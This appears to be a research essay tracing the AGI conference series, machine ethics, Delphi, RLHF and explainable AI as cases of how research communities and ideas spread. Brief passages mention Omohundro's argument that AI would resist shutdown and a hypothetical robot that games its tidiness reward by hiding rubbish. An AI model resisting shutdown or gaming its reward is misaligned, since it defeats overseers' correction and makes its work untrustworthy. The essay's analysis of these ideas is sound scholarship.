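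AIXI's preference for short programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. It makes AIXI attractive to theorists, who can prove things about an agent that learns in any environment a computer could produce. But no computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs, so AIXI could never finish deciding which ones to keep. Researchers can only approximate it, and Sergey Pankov presented one approximation in Memphis.

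Pei Wang, who edited the first proceedings with Goertzel and Stan Franklin, thinks of intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge, time and memory are all insufficient. In his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), no statement about the world is certain. Each has a truth value made of two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the amount of positive evidence divided by the total amount of evidence. Confidence is the total divided by the sum of the total and a constant *k*, usually 1.

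If NARS has observed four swans and three were white, the statement "swans are white" has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. After 400 swans, 300 of them white, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be 400/401, or about 0.998. The higher the confidence, the less one more observation could change the frequency. After four swans, a fifth would change the frequency to 4/5 = 0.8 or 3/5 = 0.6, a range of 0.2, which is one minus the confidence. After 400 swans, one more would hardly change it. A single probability of 0.75 wouldn't distinguish the two cases, although statisticians have other ways to do so.

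NARS can also combine separate bodies of evidence. If another source had seen one swan, a white one, the pooled evidence would be four white swans out of five, with a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 5/6, or about 0.83. These calculations take little computation, which suits a system that must answer before it has processed all its knowledge.

Other researchers built cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind with parts for perception, memory, attention and action. Franklin's group at Memphis developed LIDA from a psychological theory of consciousness. Several times a second, pieces of information in LIDA compete for attention, and the system sends the winner to all the other parts and selects an action. David Hart and Goertzel presented OpenCog, a software framework in which several methods, such as probabilistic logic and an evolutionary search for useful programs, share one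 network of knowledge. Goertzel hoped that when one method got stuck, the others would help.

It is hard to say which of these projects was ahead in 2008, or is ahead now. A theorem counts as progress on AIXI but has no bearing on whether LIDA resembles a human mind. A psychologist could compare LIDA's timing with human reaction times, but Wang would not mind if NARS differed from people in that respect. A good demonstration of OpenCog would show that the software worked on that task, but not whether the design could extend to others.

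Legg and Hutter proposed a common measure that scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and it ignores the agent's use of time and memory, which Wang regards as central. The conference organisers also knew that comparing systems was a problem. In their *Preliminary Call for Papers* for 2009, they planned a session on evaluating AGI systems, with Laird as chair.

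The measure was still under discussion sixteen years later. dblp's *18th AGI 2025* lists a paper on a version of Legg and Hutter's measure that takes resources into account, and another that applies a practical test of general intelligence to deep Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Mainstream researchers had simpler tests, such as ImageNet, a shared test of image recognition. In 2012 a neural network made far fewer errors on it than its rivals, and much of computer vision changed its methods within a few years. No paper on AIXI, NARS or LIDA could have had that effect, however good it was, because the other groups had not agreed on a test that could show its approach was better.

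### What neutrality gained and cost

Goertzel made this variety a policy. He describes the conferences' "utter neutrality" about approaches as a key feature, and contrasts them with two narrower series, one on biologically inspired cognitive architectures (BICA) and one on cognitive systems. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to a particular method, and he wanted to keep the two separate, even though he had strong opinions about which methods would work.

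Neutrality was practical because no approach had enough supporters to fill an annual conference alone, and a community built around one method might have collapsed with it. The policy let the groups share a publisher and a programme committee while continuing their own work. The 2020 meeting included a full-day NARS workshop and separate OpenCog tutorials, according to AGI Conference.

Because the series was neutral, people who worried about AGI could also present their work there. In Memphis, Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", an early argument that advanced AI systems would tend to resist being switched off. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares contributed a paper on self-reference in self-improving systems (dblp, *7. AGI 2014*). Few leading AI conferences at that time would have been an obvious place for either subject.

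The drawback was that members shared a goal but little foundational knowledge. Snodin and Kinniment's definition of an established field requires both. An expert on logic is poorly placed to check a theorem about AIXI, so acceptance gave outsiders weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it would have in a narrower field. The 2025 proceedings include machine learning papers alongside one titled "A Soul in the Machine?", and twelve of the 72 titles that year contain the word "consciousness". Most machine-learning researchers would struggle to test or build on such papers, although consciousness is a respectable subject in philosophy and neuroscience.

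The conference series was somewhat open to mainstream methods. In 2014 the organisers held the conference immediately after AAAI's main meeting in Quebec City, and Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. In 2025 Laird and two colleagues presented a paper that applied ideas from cognitive architectures to agents built on large language models (LLMs).

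But Goertzel himself is less neutral in AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), where he claims that making LLMs bigger won't produce AI with the full range of human abilities, and that every serious researcher in the field knows this. Many people outside the community also doubt that larger language models will be enough, but his claim implies that anyone who disagrees is not a serious AGI researcher, which would exclude a good part of the industry.

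### Papers and attendance

Nearly every volume of the proceedings is titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, and most include a count of submissions. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009) reported 67 for the second conference, a substantial increase on the first. The number reached 103 in Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), then fell for most of a decade, to 80 in Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012), 65 in Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014) and 30 in Hammer, Agrawal and colleagues (2019).

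| Conference | Submissions | Papers published | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Arlington | 67 | 46 | 69% |
| 2011, Mountain View | 103 | 54 | 52% |
| 2012, Oxford | 80 | 34 | 43% |
| 2014, Quebec City | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| 2017, Melbourne | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| 2018, Prague | 52 | 29 | 56% |
| 2019, Shenzhen | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 2020, online | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| 2024, Seattle | 55 | 25 | 45% |
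| 2025, Reykjavik | 179 | 72 | 40% |
| 2026, San Francisco | 167 | 60 | 36% |

The counts of published papers cover short papers and posters where the editors included them. Location probably explains some of the changes from year to year. Mountain View is in Silicon Valley, and AGI Conference noted at the time that the Prague conference was part of a larger event on human-level AI. Submissions doubled in 2020, when the conference went online and nobody had to travel (proceedings edited by Goertzel, Panov and colleagues, 2020).

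Location can't explain the whole decline. Submissions to the AGI series fell by 71 percent between 2011 and 2019, while deep learning transformed mainstream AI and the leading conferences grew several times over. The AGI community was devoted to the original goal of AI, but it missed most of this expansion, the largest in the history of AI research. By 2019 the series was accepting 70 percent of submissions, while leading conferences usually accepted about a quarter.

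Submissions recovered suddenly in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) drew 179, more than three times as many as the year before, and the volume by Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2026) drew 167. By then AGI had become a famous term, so more people were looking for somewhere to send papers about it. The series has become more selective as a result, but it is still small compared with NeurIPS, which publishes several thousand papers a year in its main track.

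Attendance is harder to trace. The organisers limited the 2009 conference to 150 people, about twice as many as attend a large AAAI symposium. AGI Conference's *Announcement* (2011) reports that the 2011 conference sold out and had more than 200 registrations, the most up to then.

Recent attendance figures are hard to reconcile. The 2026 conference website gives annual attendance as over 500, including people online. But in May 2026 the AGI Society, the nonprofit that runs the series, wrote that it had welcomed over 1,000 people since 2008. Both could be true if most people return each year, or if the Society's total leaves out online viewers. Neither figure counts registrations for a particular meeting, so the 2011 figure is the best evidence available, and it suggests a community of a few hundred.

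### Publishers, sponsors and founders

Springer has published the proceedings in its Lecture Notes series since 2011, as dblp's *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* shows. This made the papers easy to find and gave authors a recognised publication. But the series also includes many small conferences, so inclusion is weak evidence of the AGI conference's standing.

The community also has a journal, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Wang has led. Muehlhauser observed in 2013 that it had been quiet for most of its history. Goertzel answered that Wang had deliberately chosen quality over quantity, and that the journal was not yet in the Science Citation Index, a list of journals that many universities use to assess their staff. Many academics get credit only for papers in journals on the list, so those with a strong paper on AGI had a good reason to send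 it elsewhere, which would have made it harder for the journal to improve.

Goertzel published a paper on AGI in *AI Magazine*, AAAI's general periodical, with co-authors who included people from IBM and some respected figures from an older generation of AI research. The paper is better evidence of outside approval than anything in the community's own journal.

The conferences have run on little money. The 2009 meeting, again in cooperation with AAAI, had sponsorships totaling $16,000, with one of $10,000, one of $2,000 and four of $1,000. One of the smaller sponsors was Goertzel's company, Novamente. The four paper prizes announced for 2026 add up to $3,500. Individual members of the AGI community may well hold public grants through their universities, but the series itself shows no sign of the diverse and consistent funding that an established field can expect.

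The series still depends on Goertzel, though less than it once did. He co-edited at least twelve of the fifteen proceedings volumes from 2008 to 2022 and none of the four since, a handover that many small communities never manage. Some of the newer editors are long-standing members. Matthew Iklé, who co-edited the 2025 and 2026 volumes, wrote a paper with Goertzel for the first conference, and Kristinn Thórisson, who co-edited the 2024 volume, had also co-edited the 2011 one. Others, such as Michael Bennett, who co-edited the 2025 volume, joined much later.

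Goertzel nevertheless remains chairman of the AGI Society and chief executive of SingularityNET, a company that develops AI and blockchain software. *AGI-26*, the society's call for papers for 2026, gives a SingularityNET address for questions about submissions. Goertzel was an author of five papers at the first conference and five at the 2025 conference. The series could probably find editors without him, but it is less clear whether it could find a new host and new funding, since it has never had to.

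### The 2026 conference and the case for the series

The nineteenth conference took place at San Francisco State University and online on 27–30 July 2026. The programme included peer-reviewed papers, demonstrations, tutorials and an Investor Day. The announced speakers included the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind.

The AI Collective (2026) became an official partner shortly before the meeting. The network claims more than 250,000 AI developers, founders and other practitioners as members, and the organisers agreed to open speaking slots to them. The partnership could bring in people who build AI systems for a living, and perhaps new sponsors, but it is less likely to impress academic researchers, who care mainly about how a conference selects its papers.

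Defenders of the series can point to its nineteen annual meetings on four continents, a considerable achievement for a community with so little money, especially since it kept going through the decline of the 2010s. Several early members are still active, including Goertzel, Wang, Laird, Bringsjord and Alexei Samsonovich, who all had papers at both the first conference and the eighteenth. The series has also given isolated researchers a place to meet, and Goertzel credits it with many collaborations and friendships.

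Past keynote speakers also include Bengio, Richard Sutton, Peter Norvig and François Chollet, all well known in mainstream AI. But Goertzel explains in the interview that people who don't think of themselves as AGI researchers, and wouldn't submit a paper, may still accept an invitation to give a keynote. He uses these invitations to interest them in the community. Their acceptance shows that they didn't regard the conference as disreputable, but not that they read its proceedings or would hire its students. A better test of their interest would be how many later submitted papers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave the keynote in 2009 and co-edited the proceedings two years later, is the clearest example of a prominent speaker taking on work for the series.

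Goertzel's largest claim is that the conferences changed AI indirectly, by making AGI a more legitimate subject. He thinks they helped other small series, such as BICA, seem natural and acceptable, and that their growing legitimacy helped him place the article in *AI Magazine*. He admits that nobody can measure this influence, because nobody knows how AI would have developed without his efforts, but he estimates that they had "serious impact".

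His examples are modest. BICA is itself a small conference, and one magazine article is a limited success. The spread of the term "AGI" is better evidence, since large AI laboratories eventually adopted it as the name of their goal. But they might have pursued the same goal under another name, and their interest grew fastest after improvements in language models that owed little to AIXI, NARS or OpenCog.

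By the measures mainstream researchers care about, the series is still marginal. Goertzel nearly accepted this description in July 2026, when he said that the push towards AGI was emerging from "the niche research world" that had fostered it. That push now includes some of the richest companies in the world, and most of their researchers publish outside the conference series.

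## Ideas that spread without the community that first met around them

The spread of the term "AGI" to the large laboratories is an example of absorption, because the term travelled while the community stayed small. An idea can become widespread by four routes, and each leaves different evidence:

- People carry it. Members of the community take jobs elsewhere and keep working on the idea, so their names appear on the first projects in the new place.
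- Outsiders read the early work. They cite it where they choose a method or frame a question, and their designs resemble it in details that two groups would be unlikely to hit on separately.
- Outsiders take only the word. They use the term but define it in their own way, and build on none of the community's results.
- Outsiders reach the same question independently. Their work began earlier or grew out of problems they already had, and they cite different predecessors.

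Dates and reference lists are the most useful evidence of how an idea spread, but they can mislead. A researcher can pick up an idea in conversation and never cite its source, or find an early paper after finishing their own work and cite it out of courtesy.

### How "AGI" reached the laboratories

The clearest link between the early AGI circle and the large laboratories is Shane Legg. He suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, wrote his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter, and in 2010 founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company aimed at general intelligence from the start, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the centre of that company's mission and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

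A person brought the term "artificial general intelligence" to DeepMind. Its path to OpenAI is harder to trace, because by then many people who hoped to build such systems were using it. Its meaning also changed as it spread. OpenAI's definition concerns paid work. Legg and Hutter's measure concerns rewards across all computable environments, and Pei Wang's definition concerns adapting with too little knowledge and time, so a machine could satisfy one of the three and fail the others.

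Some technical ideas also spread, though few of them started at the conferences. Hutter defined AIXI six years before the first AGI workshop. Joel Veness, who had worked with him on a program that approximates it, later joined DeepMind. He co-wrote the paper on DeepMind's system for playing Atari games with Legg and many others. But that system combined a neural network with Q-learning, a method from 1989, and unlike AIXI, it did not weight possible programs by their length. DeepMind hired people who knew AIXI well, but it became known for its work in mainstream reinforcement learning.

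Legg and Hutter's measure had more influence on how people test AI. François Chollet, who was outside the community, discussed it in 2019 when he introduced the puzzles that led to ARC-AGI-3, a current test of how efficiently a system learns to act in unfamiliar environments. His own definition of intelligence uses the same branch of mathematics, which measures complexity by the length of a program. He could have read about the measure without the conferences, since Legg and Hutter had published it in a philosophy journal.

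Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives of advanced AI systems is the best evidence that the conferences had influence outside their own community. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and researchers who study whether AI systems resist being switched off still cite it. It is probably the most influential paper from the Memphis conference, but it warns about what an AGI might do rather than proposing how to build one.

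### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

The term AGI has spread much further than any agreement about its meaning. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) noted that he gave no definition.

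Much of the argument was about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported a score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and this one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's internal states and manages its context in a way suited to that model. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) explains that neither figure is wrong. The Standard harness compares models under common conditions, and the adapter measures something different.

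The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent in July when OpenAI used settings that kept its reasoning between steps and summarised old context. Such settings clearly matter a great deal, but Sol still scored far below Astra with them, so the model must account for much of the difference.

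Even a perfect score would not show that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize pointed out that its environments are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. On the day of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. He later estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

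OpenAI's own definition of AGI requires evidence about work, but the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The two sides therefore argued from a puzzle test, a critic's checklist and an economic standard that nobody had applied. Most people who now use the term "AGI" took it from a community they were never part of, and a newcomer could follow the whole dispute without having heard of AIXI, NARS or the conferences.

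### Machine ethics and value alignment

Mainstream AI researchers took up a question close to that of machine ethics under the name value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people value. Both fields concern the machine's own behaviour, but their researchers worry about different failures. The Andersons wanted a machine to find the right principle and cite it as a reason. Alignment researchers ask whether a capable system will pursue the aims its designers intended, especially when nobody is checking.

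Suppose a household robot can explain perfectly why honesty matters, but its training rewarded it whenever a room looked tidy. If it hides rubbish under the bed, its training has failed, even though its ethical principles may be fine. A machine ethicist would want to improve how the robot applies its principles, while an alignment researcher would look first at the reward.

Alignment research mostly developed independently. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long proposal for "Friendly AI" in 2001, four years before the machine ethics symposium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who did much to popularise the term "value alignment" from about 2014, built on his earlier work on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, who was then trying to build a field of Friendly AI research, Goertzel correctly predicted that the name would not catch on in universities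 or companies, although the underlying concern did catch on.

Some scholars outside machine ethics read its founders. Czyszczoń (2025), in a paper from Poland's War Studies University, examines whether Moor's four kinds of ethical agent are still useful under the European Union's AI Act. Moor's classification still has influence nineteen years after he published it, but that influence is on law and security studies and does little for the community's standing among AI researchers.

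### Delphi, a machine that predicts moral judgements

Work on moral judgement in language models is closer to the aims of the 2005 symposium. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. A user types a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. It labels killing a bear unacceptable, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child unacceptable.

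The team merged four existing collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mainly from educated white Americans who did the work online for pay. It converted these into questions and answers, and trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to predict the answers. Three members of the team had earlier helped to train this model on commonsense questions. Moral verdicts often depend on commonsense knowledge. For example, someone who knows nothing about electricity cannot judge a request that a child touch an electric socket with a coin.

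*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8 percent of unseen examples, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. The older GPT-3 matched 60.2 percent, or 82.8 percent with examples in its prompt. The comparison favours Delphi, because it was trained on other examples from the same collection as the test. Delphi also reached 86.9 percent with only 0.1 percent of the training examples, fewer than two thousand judgements, which suggests that much of its ability came from the underlying language model and its commonsense training.

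To look for social bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities, such as "poor people", and asked Delphi about all 8,094 combinations. It denied the right in about 105 of them (1.3 percent), most often for people of low social status or from regions in conflict. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the errors therefore seem to reflect the fact that poor people often cannot exercise their rights, rather than a judgment that they shouldn't have them.

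The public found worse errors within days of Delphi's launch in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. The institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that users had to accept before asking anything. Delphi had received over four million queries by the time the team revised its preprint.

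The team later built a hybrid version to catch such errors. It splits a situation into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each piece. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as the one against killing. It then marks contradictory verdicts, searches for the largest set with the fewest contradictions, and takes a majority vote. Delphi alone labeled "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but the hybrid labeled it wrong. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate on difficult queries from the public and 2.0 percent less accurate on ordinary ones.

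A more basic objection is that not all the data are moral. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) classes Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy as medical advice, and its answer that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee as a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues reply in the journal version that they included both morality and social convention because psychologists have found no coherent line between them. This may cover the coffee answer, but not the soy milk answer, because an allergy isn't a convention. The 92.8 percent figure therefore measures how well Delphi predicts people's approval and disapproval in general, and moral judgement is only part of that.

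Both Delphi papers cite the machine ethics community. They draw on Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* for the contrast between top-down and bottom-up designs, and the journal version cites the book again in support of combining the two. The journal version also cites an article by Susan Leigh Anderson on Asimov's laws. The Delphi researchers, who came from outside the community, had evidently read some of its early work and used it to describe their own.

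The method has other origins. Jiang and colleagues trace it to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers should look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. Their data came from language researchers. The nearest forerunner at the symposium was Rzepka and Araki's plan for a robot that would search the web for ordinary people's opinions. Yet the Delphi team describes its system as one of the first to take a bottom-up, descriptive approach to ethics. The team probably arrived at this approach independently, since learning from large numbers of examples was by then normal in AI. The 2021 preprint, published sixteen years after the symposium, has a section called "The Emerging Field of Machine Ethics", which is mostly about biased language models.

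### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a useful contrast, because both the method and its inventors prospered. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, several of whom worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained systems by asking people to compare pairs of attempts at a task. Developers later adapted the method to language models:

1. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
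2. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If the scores of answers A and B are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). A lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and other companies soon adopted it. The people who developed the method helped spread it, because they already worked at laboratories that could use it. They also published the 2017 paper in the main track of NeurIPS, and the method met a commercial need for models that would follow instructions. Hibbard had argued in 2005 that ethics belonged in the reward. RLHF does roughly that with people's preferences, but there is no sign that its inventors got the idea from him.

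Keyword searches of the preprint server arXiv find 25 papers on RLHF and related methods from 2021, 275 from 2023 and 1,777 from 2025, a 71-fold increase in four years. Over the same period, the number of AI safety papers, counting each paper once, grew 11-fold, from 351 to 3,813. One interpretation is that RLHF stopped being a safety topic and became ordinary engineering.

The interpretation is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it. The search terms include direct preference optimisation, a related method introduced in 2023, so some of the growth comes from newer techniques. Few people used the name RLHF in 2021, so the starting figure may be too low. A paper can also match because its abstract mentions the method in passing.

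Above all, the search doesn't separate safety research from other work. If 20 of the 25 papers in 2021 and 400 of the 1,777 in 2025 were about safety, the safety share would have fallen from 80 to 23 percent, but the number of safety papers on RLHF would have grown twentyfold. To find out what happened, someone would have to read a sample of papers from each year and record each paper's aim.

### Would the ideas have spread anyway?

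Goertzel thinks his community-building had a serious effect on AI, but he also says that a rise in interest was already "waiting to happen" among researchers who hid their AGI ambitions. He means this as advice about timing, but it also weakens his claim. If so many people were ready, someone else could have brought them together a few years later, or a successful company could have made the subject respectable without any conference.

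Submissions to the AGI conferences fell while DeepMind and OpenAI were making general intelligence a famous goal, and surged when the term was already in wide use. This timing suggests that the laboratories did more for the conferences than the reverse. Legg also met Hassabis at University College London, where both were doing research, and not at an AGI meeting.

Defenders of the community can argue that its main effect came earlier and left few traces. In 2010 a founder who wanted to build general intelligence could point to a name, a book and a few professors who took the goal seriously, which may have made it easier to recruit people and raise money. Nobody can rule this out, but the argument would be more convincing if early employees or investors had said that the conferences influenced them. Without such testimony, the community deserves credit for the name and for giving Omohundro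 a place to present his argument, but not for the pursuit of AGI itself.

Machine ethics has an even weaker claim to credit. Alignment researchers had their own starting points, and Jiang and colleagues could have described Delphi without Wallach and Allen's terms, since they compare it with the older contrast in AI between hand-written rules and learning from examples. The 2005 community was early, and some of its members saw clearly what would matter, but that does not show that it caused the later work.

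### How to score an absorbed case

In an absorbed case, the idea and the community need separate scores. The community "fails" if it does not gain standing, even if it still meets, as the AGI community and the machine ethicists both do.

| Case | What spread | Main route | The idea | The community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | The word, and an argument about danger | Legg carried the word; others borrowed it | The name succeeded, the designs did not | Marginal |
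| Machine ethics | The question, and some vocabulary | Independent work, with some outside readers | The question succeeded, the early methods did not | Marginal |
| RLHF | A training method | Its inventors carried it | Succeeded | Gained high standing |

Whether AGI and machine ethics count as successes depends on the decision being made. A funder estimating whether a first workshop will lead to an established field should count both as failures, however often the terms appear in newspapers. A young researcher wondering whether an unfashionable question will still matter in twenty years can count both as successes. A funder who hopes to spread an idea by paying for meetings should credit the community only for what spread through its members or their writings, not for what outsiders worked out independently.

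Averaging the scores for a community's ideas and its standing into a "partial success" would hide the difference between a popular idea with a marginal community and a moderately successful field. Anyone comparing several cases should also choose which score to use before looking at them, because it is otherwise easy to judge the communities one likes by their ideas and the rest by their standing.

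## What became of the other 2005 AAAI fall symposia

Small research communities that people still write about, such as machine ethics and AGI, are much easier to find than a group that met once and left only a technical report. A list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes therefore gives a fairer sample.

In medical research, an inception cohort is a group of patients who are enrolled at diagnosis and all followed to learn how a disease usually develops. A sample picked later from a specialist clinic would miss patients who recovered quickly or died early. For research communities, a first symposium can serve as the starting point instead of a diagnosis, so that the cohort includes every group that held one at the same time and place, whatever became of it.

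Machine ethics was, according to AAAI, the sixth of eight symposia in AAAI's 2005 fall series, held at one hotel in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November. The eight groups form a ready-made cohort because they had the same host, format and dates. AAAI also held a one-day seminar on AI funding the day before the symposia, open to everyone who had registered.

### Outcome codes

Four codes, fixed before looking at any case, cover the main possibilities:

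- **Ended:** the group has stopped meeting, and mainstream researchers have not taken up its question.
- **Continued at small scale:** the group still meets but has little standing, and its question has not spread.
- **Absorbed:** the group's ideas have spread under other people, whether or not the group still meets.
- **Established:** the field has become self-sustaining.

Coding a group as "ended" requires positive evidence, such as a closing notice or a long gap in a series with otherwise complete records. If the evidence doesn't support any code, the case stays open. A topic's disappearance from AAAI's symposium lists isn't enough, because AAAI turns away topics that already have a yearly meeting. A group may therefore drop off the lists because its members gave up or because they founded a conference. No title from 2005 recurs in AAAI's fall 2006 list, which is consistent with either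 explanation.

| Symposium | Topic | Later meetings | Own conference or journal | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents and the Semantic Web | How software agents can use web data whose meaning machines can process | Untraced | Untraced | Open: the trail stops in 2005 |
| 2. Caring Machines: AI in Eldercare | AI that helps older people to live at home | A second symposium in November 2008, the last found | Untraced | Open: the trail stops in 2008 |
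| 3. Coevolutionary and Coadaptive Systems | Systems whose parts evolve or adapt in response to one another | Untraced | Untraced | Open: the trail stops in 2005 |
| 4. Explanation-Aware Computing | Software that can explain its answers | Six workshops, the last found in July 2012 | A workshop series only | Absorbed: explainable AI grew large, mostly under other people |
| 5. From Reactive to Anticipatory Cognitive Embodied Systems | Machines that act on expectations as well as reacting to events | Untraced | Untraced | Open: the trail stops in 2005 |
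| 6. Machine Ethics | Machines whose behaviour follows ethical principles | Several, the last found in spring 2021 | Special issues and books, but no annual conference | Absorbed: the mainstream studies a close question as value alignment |
| 7. Mixed-Initiative Problem-Solving Assistants | Software and users who take turns to lead in solving a problem | Untraced | Untraced | Open: the trail stops in 2005 |
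| 8. Roles, an Interdisciplinary Perspective | What a role is, as different disciplines understand it | Untraced | Untraced | Open: the trail stops in 2005 |

Only two of the eight cases have a code. Five others have not been traced past the symposium, but this is not evidence that no later meetings took place.

Nothing about the five topics suggests that they were weaker than machine ethics. The AAAI (2005) call for participation in Agents and the Semantic Web named two well-known invited speakers, James Hendler and Michael Wooldridge. In the first talk in the programme of the Coevolutionary and Coadaptive Systems symposium, Sevan Ficici explained that game-playing programs that evolve against one another often don't get steadily better, even though survival of the fittest should make them do so.

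### Explanation-aware computing and explainable AI

Explanation-aware computing stands out among the 2005 symposia because explainable AI later became a large subject. The symposium may at first look like the beginning of that subject.

*CFP*, the symposium's call for papers (Roth-Berghofer, 2005), listed "creating an interdisciplinary community" among the event's aims. One of the three chairs, Andrea Woody, worked in a philosophy department, and the programme committee included the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Roth-Berghofer recalled that earlier researchers had worked on explanation for expert systems, programs that apply knowledge taken from human specialists, but that this work had declined along with expert systems in the 1990s. He thought explanation mattered again because people now solved problems together with software, often from incomplete and changing descriptions, and this required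 mutual understanding.

The group, which called its meetings ExaCt, skipped 2006 and then held a workshop every year at one of three large AI conferences. dblp's *Explanation-aware Computing (ExaCt)* lists the meetings through 2011. The seventh took place in Montpellier in July 2012. In its proceedings, *Explanation-aware Computing*, Roth-Berghofer, Leake and Cassens (2012) reported that the committee accepted six of seven submissions. One contributor, Sebastian Bader, cited the "successful series" of ExaCt workshops as a sign that the area was gaining attention. No eighth meeting is known.

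Explainable AI took off about five years later. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme under that name in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes 11 teams developing explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. It also notes many recent workshops on the subject at leading conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. Michael van Lent and colleagues used the abbreviation XAI in 2004, a year before the symposium. But it became popular only after DARPA's programme, according to a review cited in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

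Lists of names give a rough test of whether the same people took part. The 2005 call for papers listed 21 people (three chairs and 18 committee members). Seven of them were among the 18 chairs and committee members of ExaCt in 2012, so the group had a stable core. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) began hosting a new series of workshops on explainable AI in 2017. *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)* (Magazzeni, 2018), the call for the second workshop, lists four chairs, none of whom was among the 21. None of the 21 is among the 14 principal investigators whom Gunning and Aha thank, either. Two of them, David Leake and Jörg Cassens, were on the IJCAI workshop's programme committee for 2020, which had about forty members.

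The strongest personal link between the 2005 symposia and explainable AI is David Aha, who co-chaired the symposium on mixed-initiative assistants. He had joined ExaCt's committee by 2012, co-chaired the 2018 workshop on explainable AI, and led the team that evaluated DARPA's programme. He may have brought some of ExaCt's concerns to this later work, but he and Gunning cite no ExaCt paper in their article. They mention only that substantial work had been done on explaining early AI systems and that the results fell short of what users needed.

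The methods also differ, as Bader's meeting-room system shows. One rule specifies full brightness wherever a user called Alice is, and another specifies half brightness throughout the room. The system averages the two and dims the lamp near her to 75 percent. It records the rules, their conditions and the averaging step as a graph. When someone asks about the lamp, it turns the relevant part of the graph into English. The explanation can be accurate because it comes from the same rules that set the lamp.

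A deep neural network has no such rules to look up, so DARPA's teams needed other approaches. Some modified the networks to learn features people can understand, and some used models with a clearer structure. Others treated the network as a black box, observed how its outputs changed with its inputs, and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. The simpler model is only an approximation, so it can explain a decision wrongly. ExaCt's researchers had mostly worked on systems built from explicit knowledge and had little to offer on this problem.

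Users' questions changed less than the methods did. In Bader's first study, 23 people tried automatic control systems and wrote down any questions they had. They asked why a lamp had dimmed, why a laptop's output had not moved to another screen, and why a projector had not switched off yet. Gunning and Aha's outline of an explainable system starts with much the same questions, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?"

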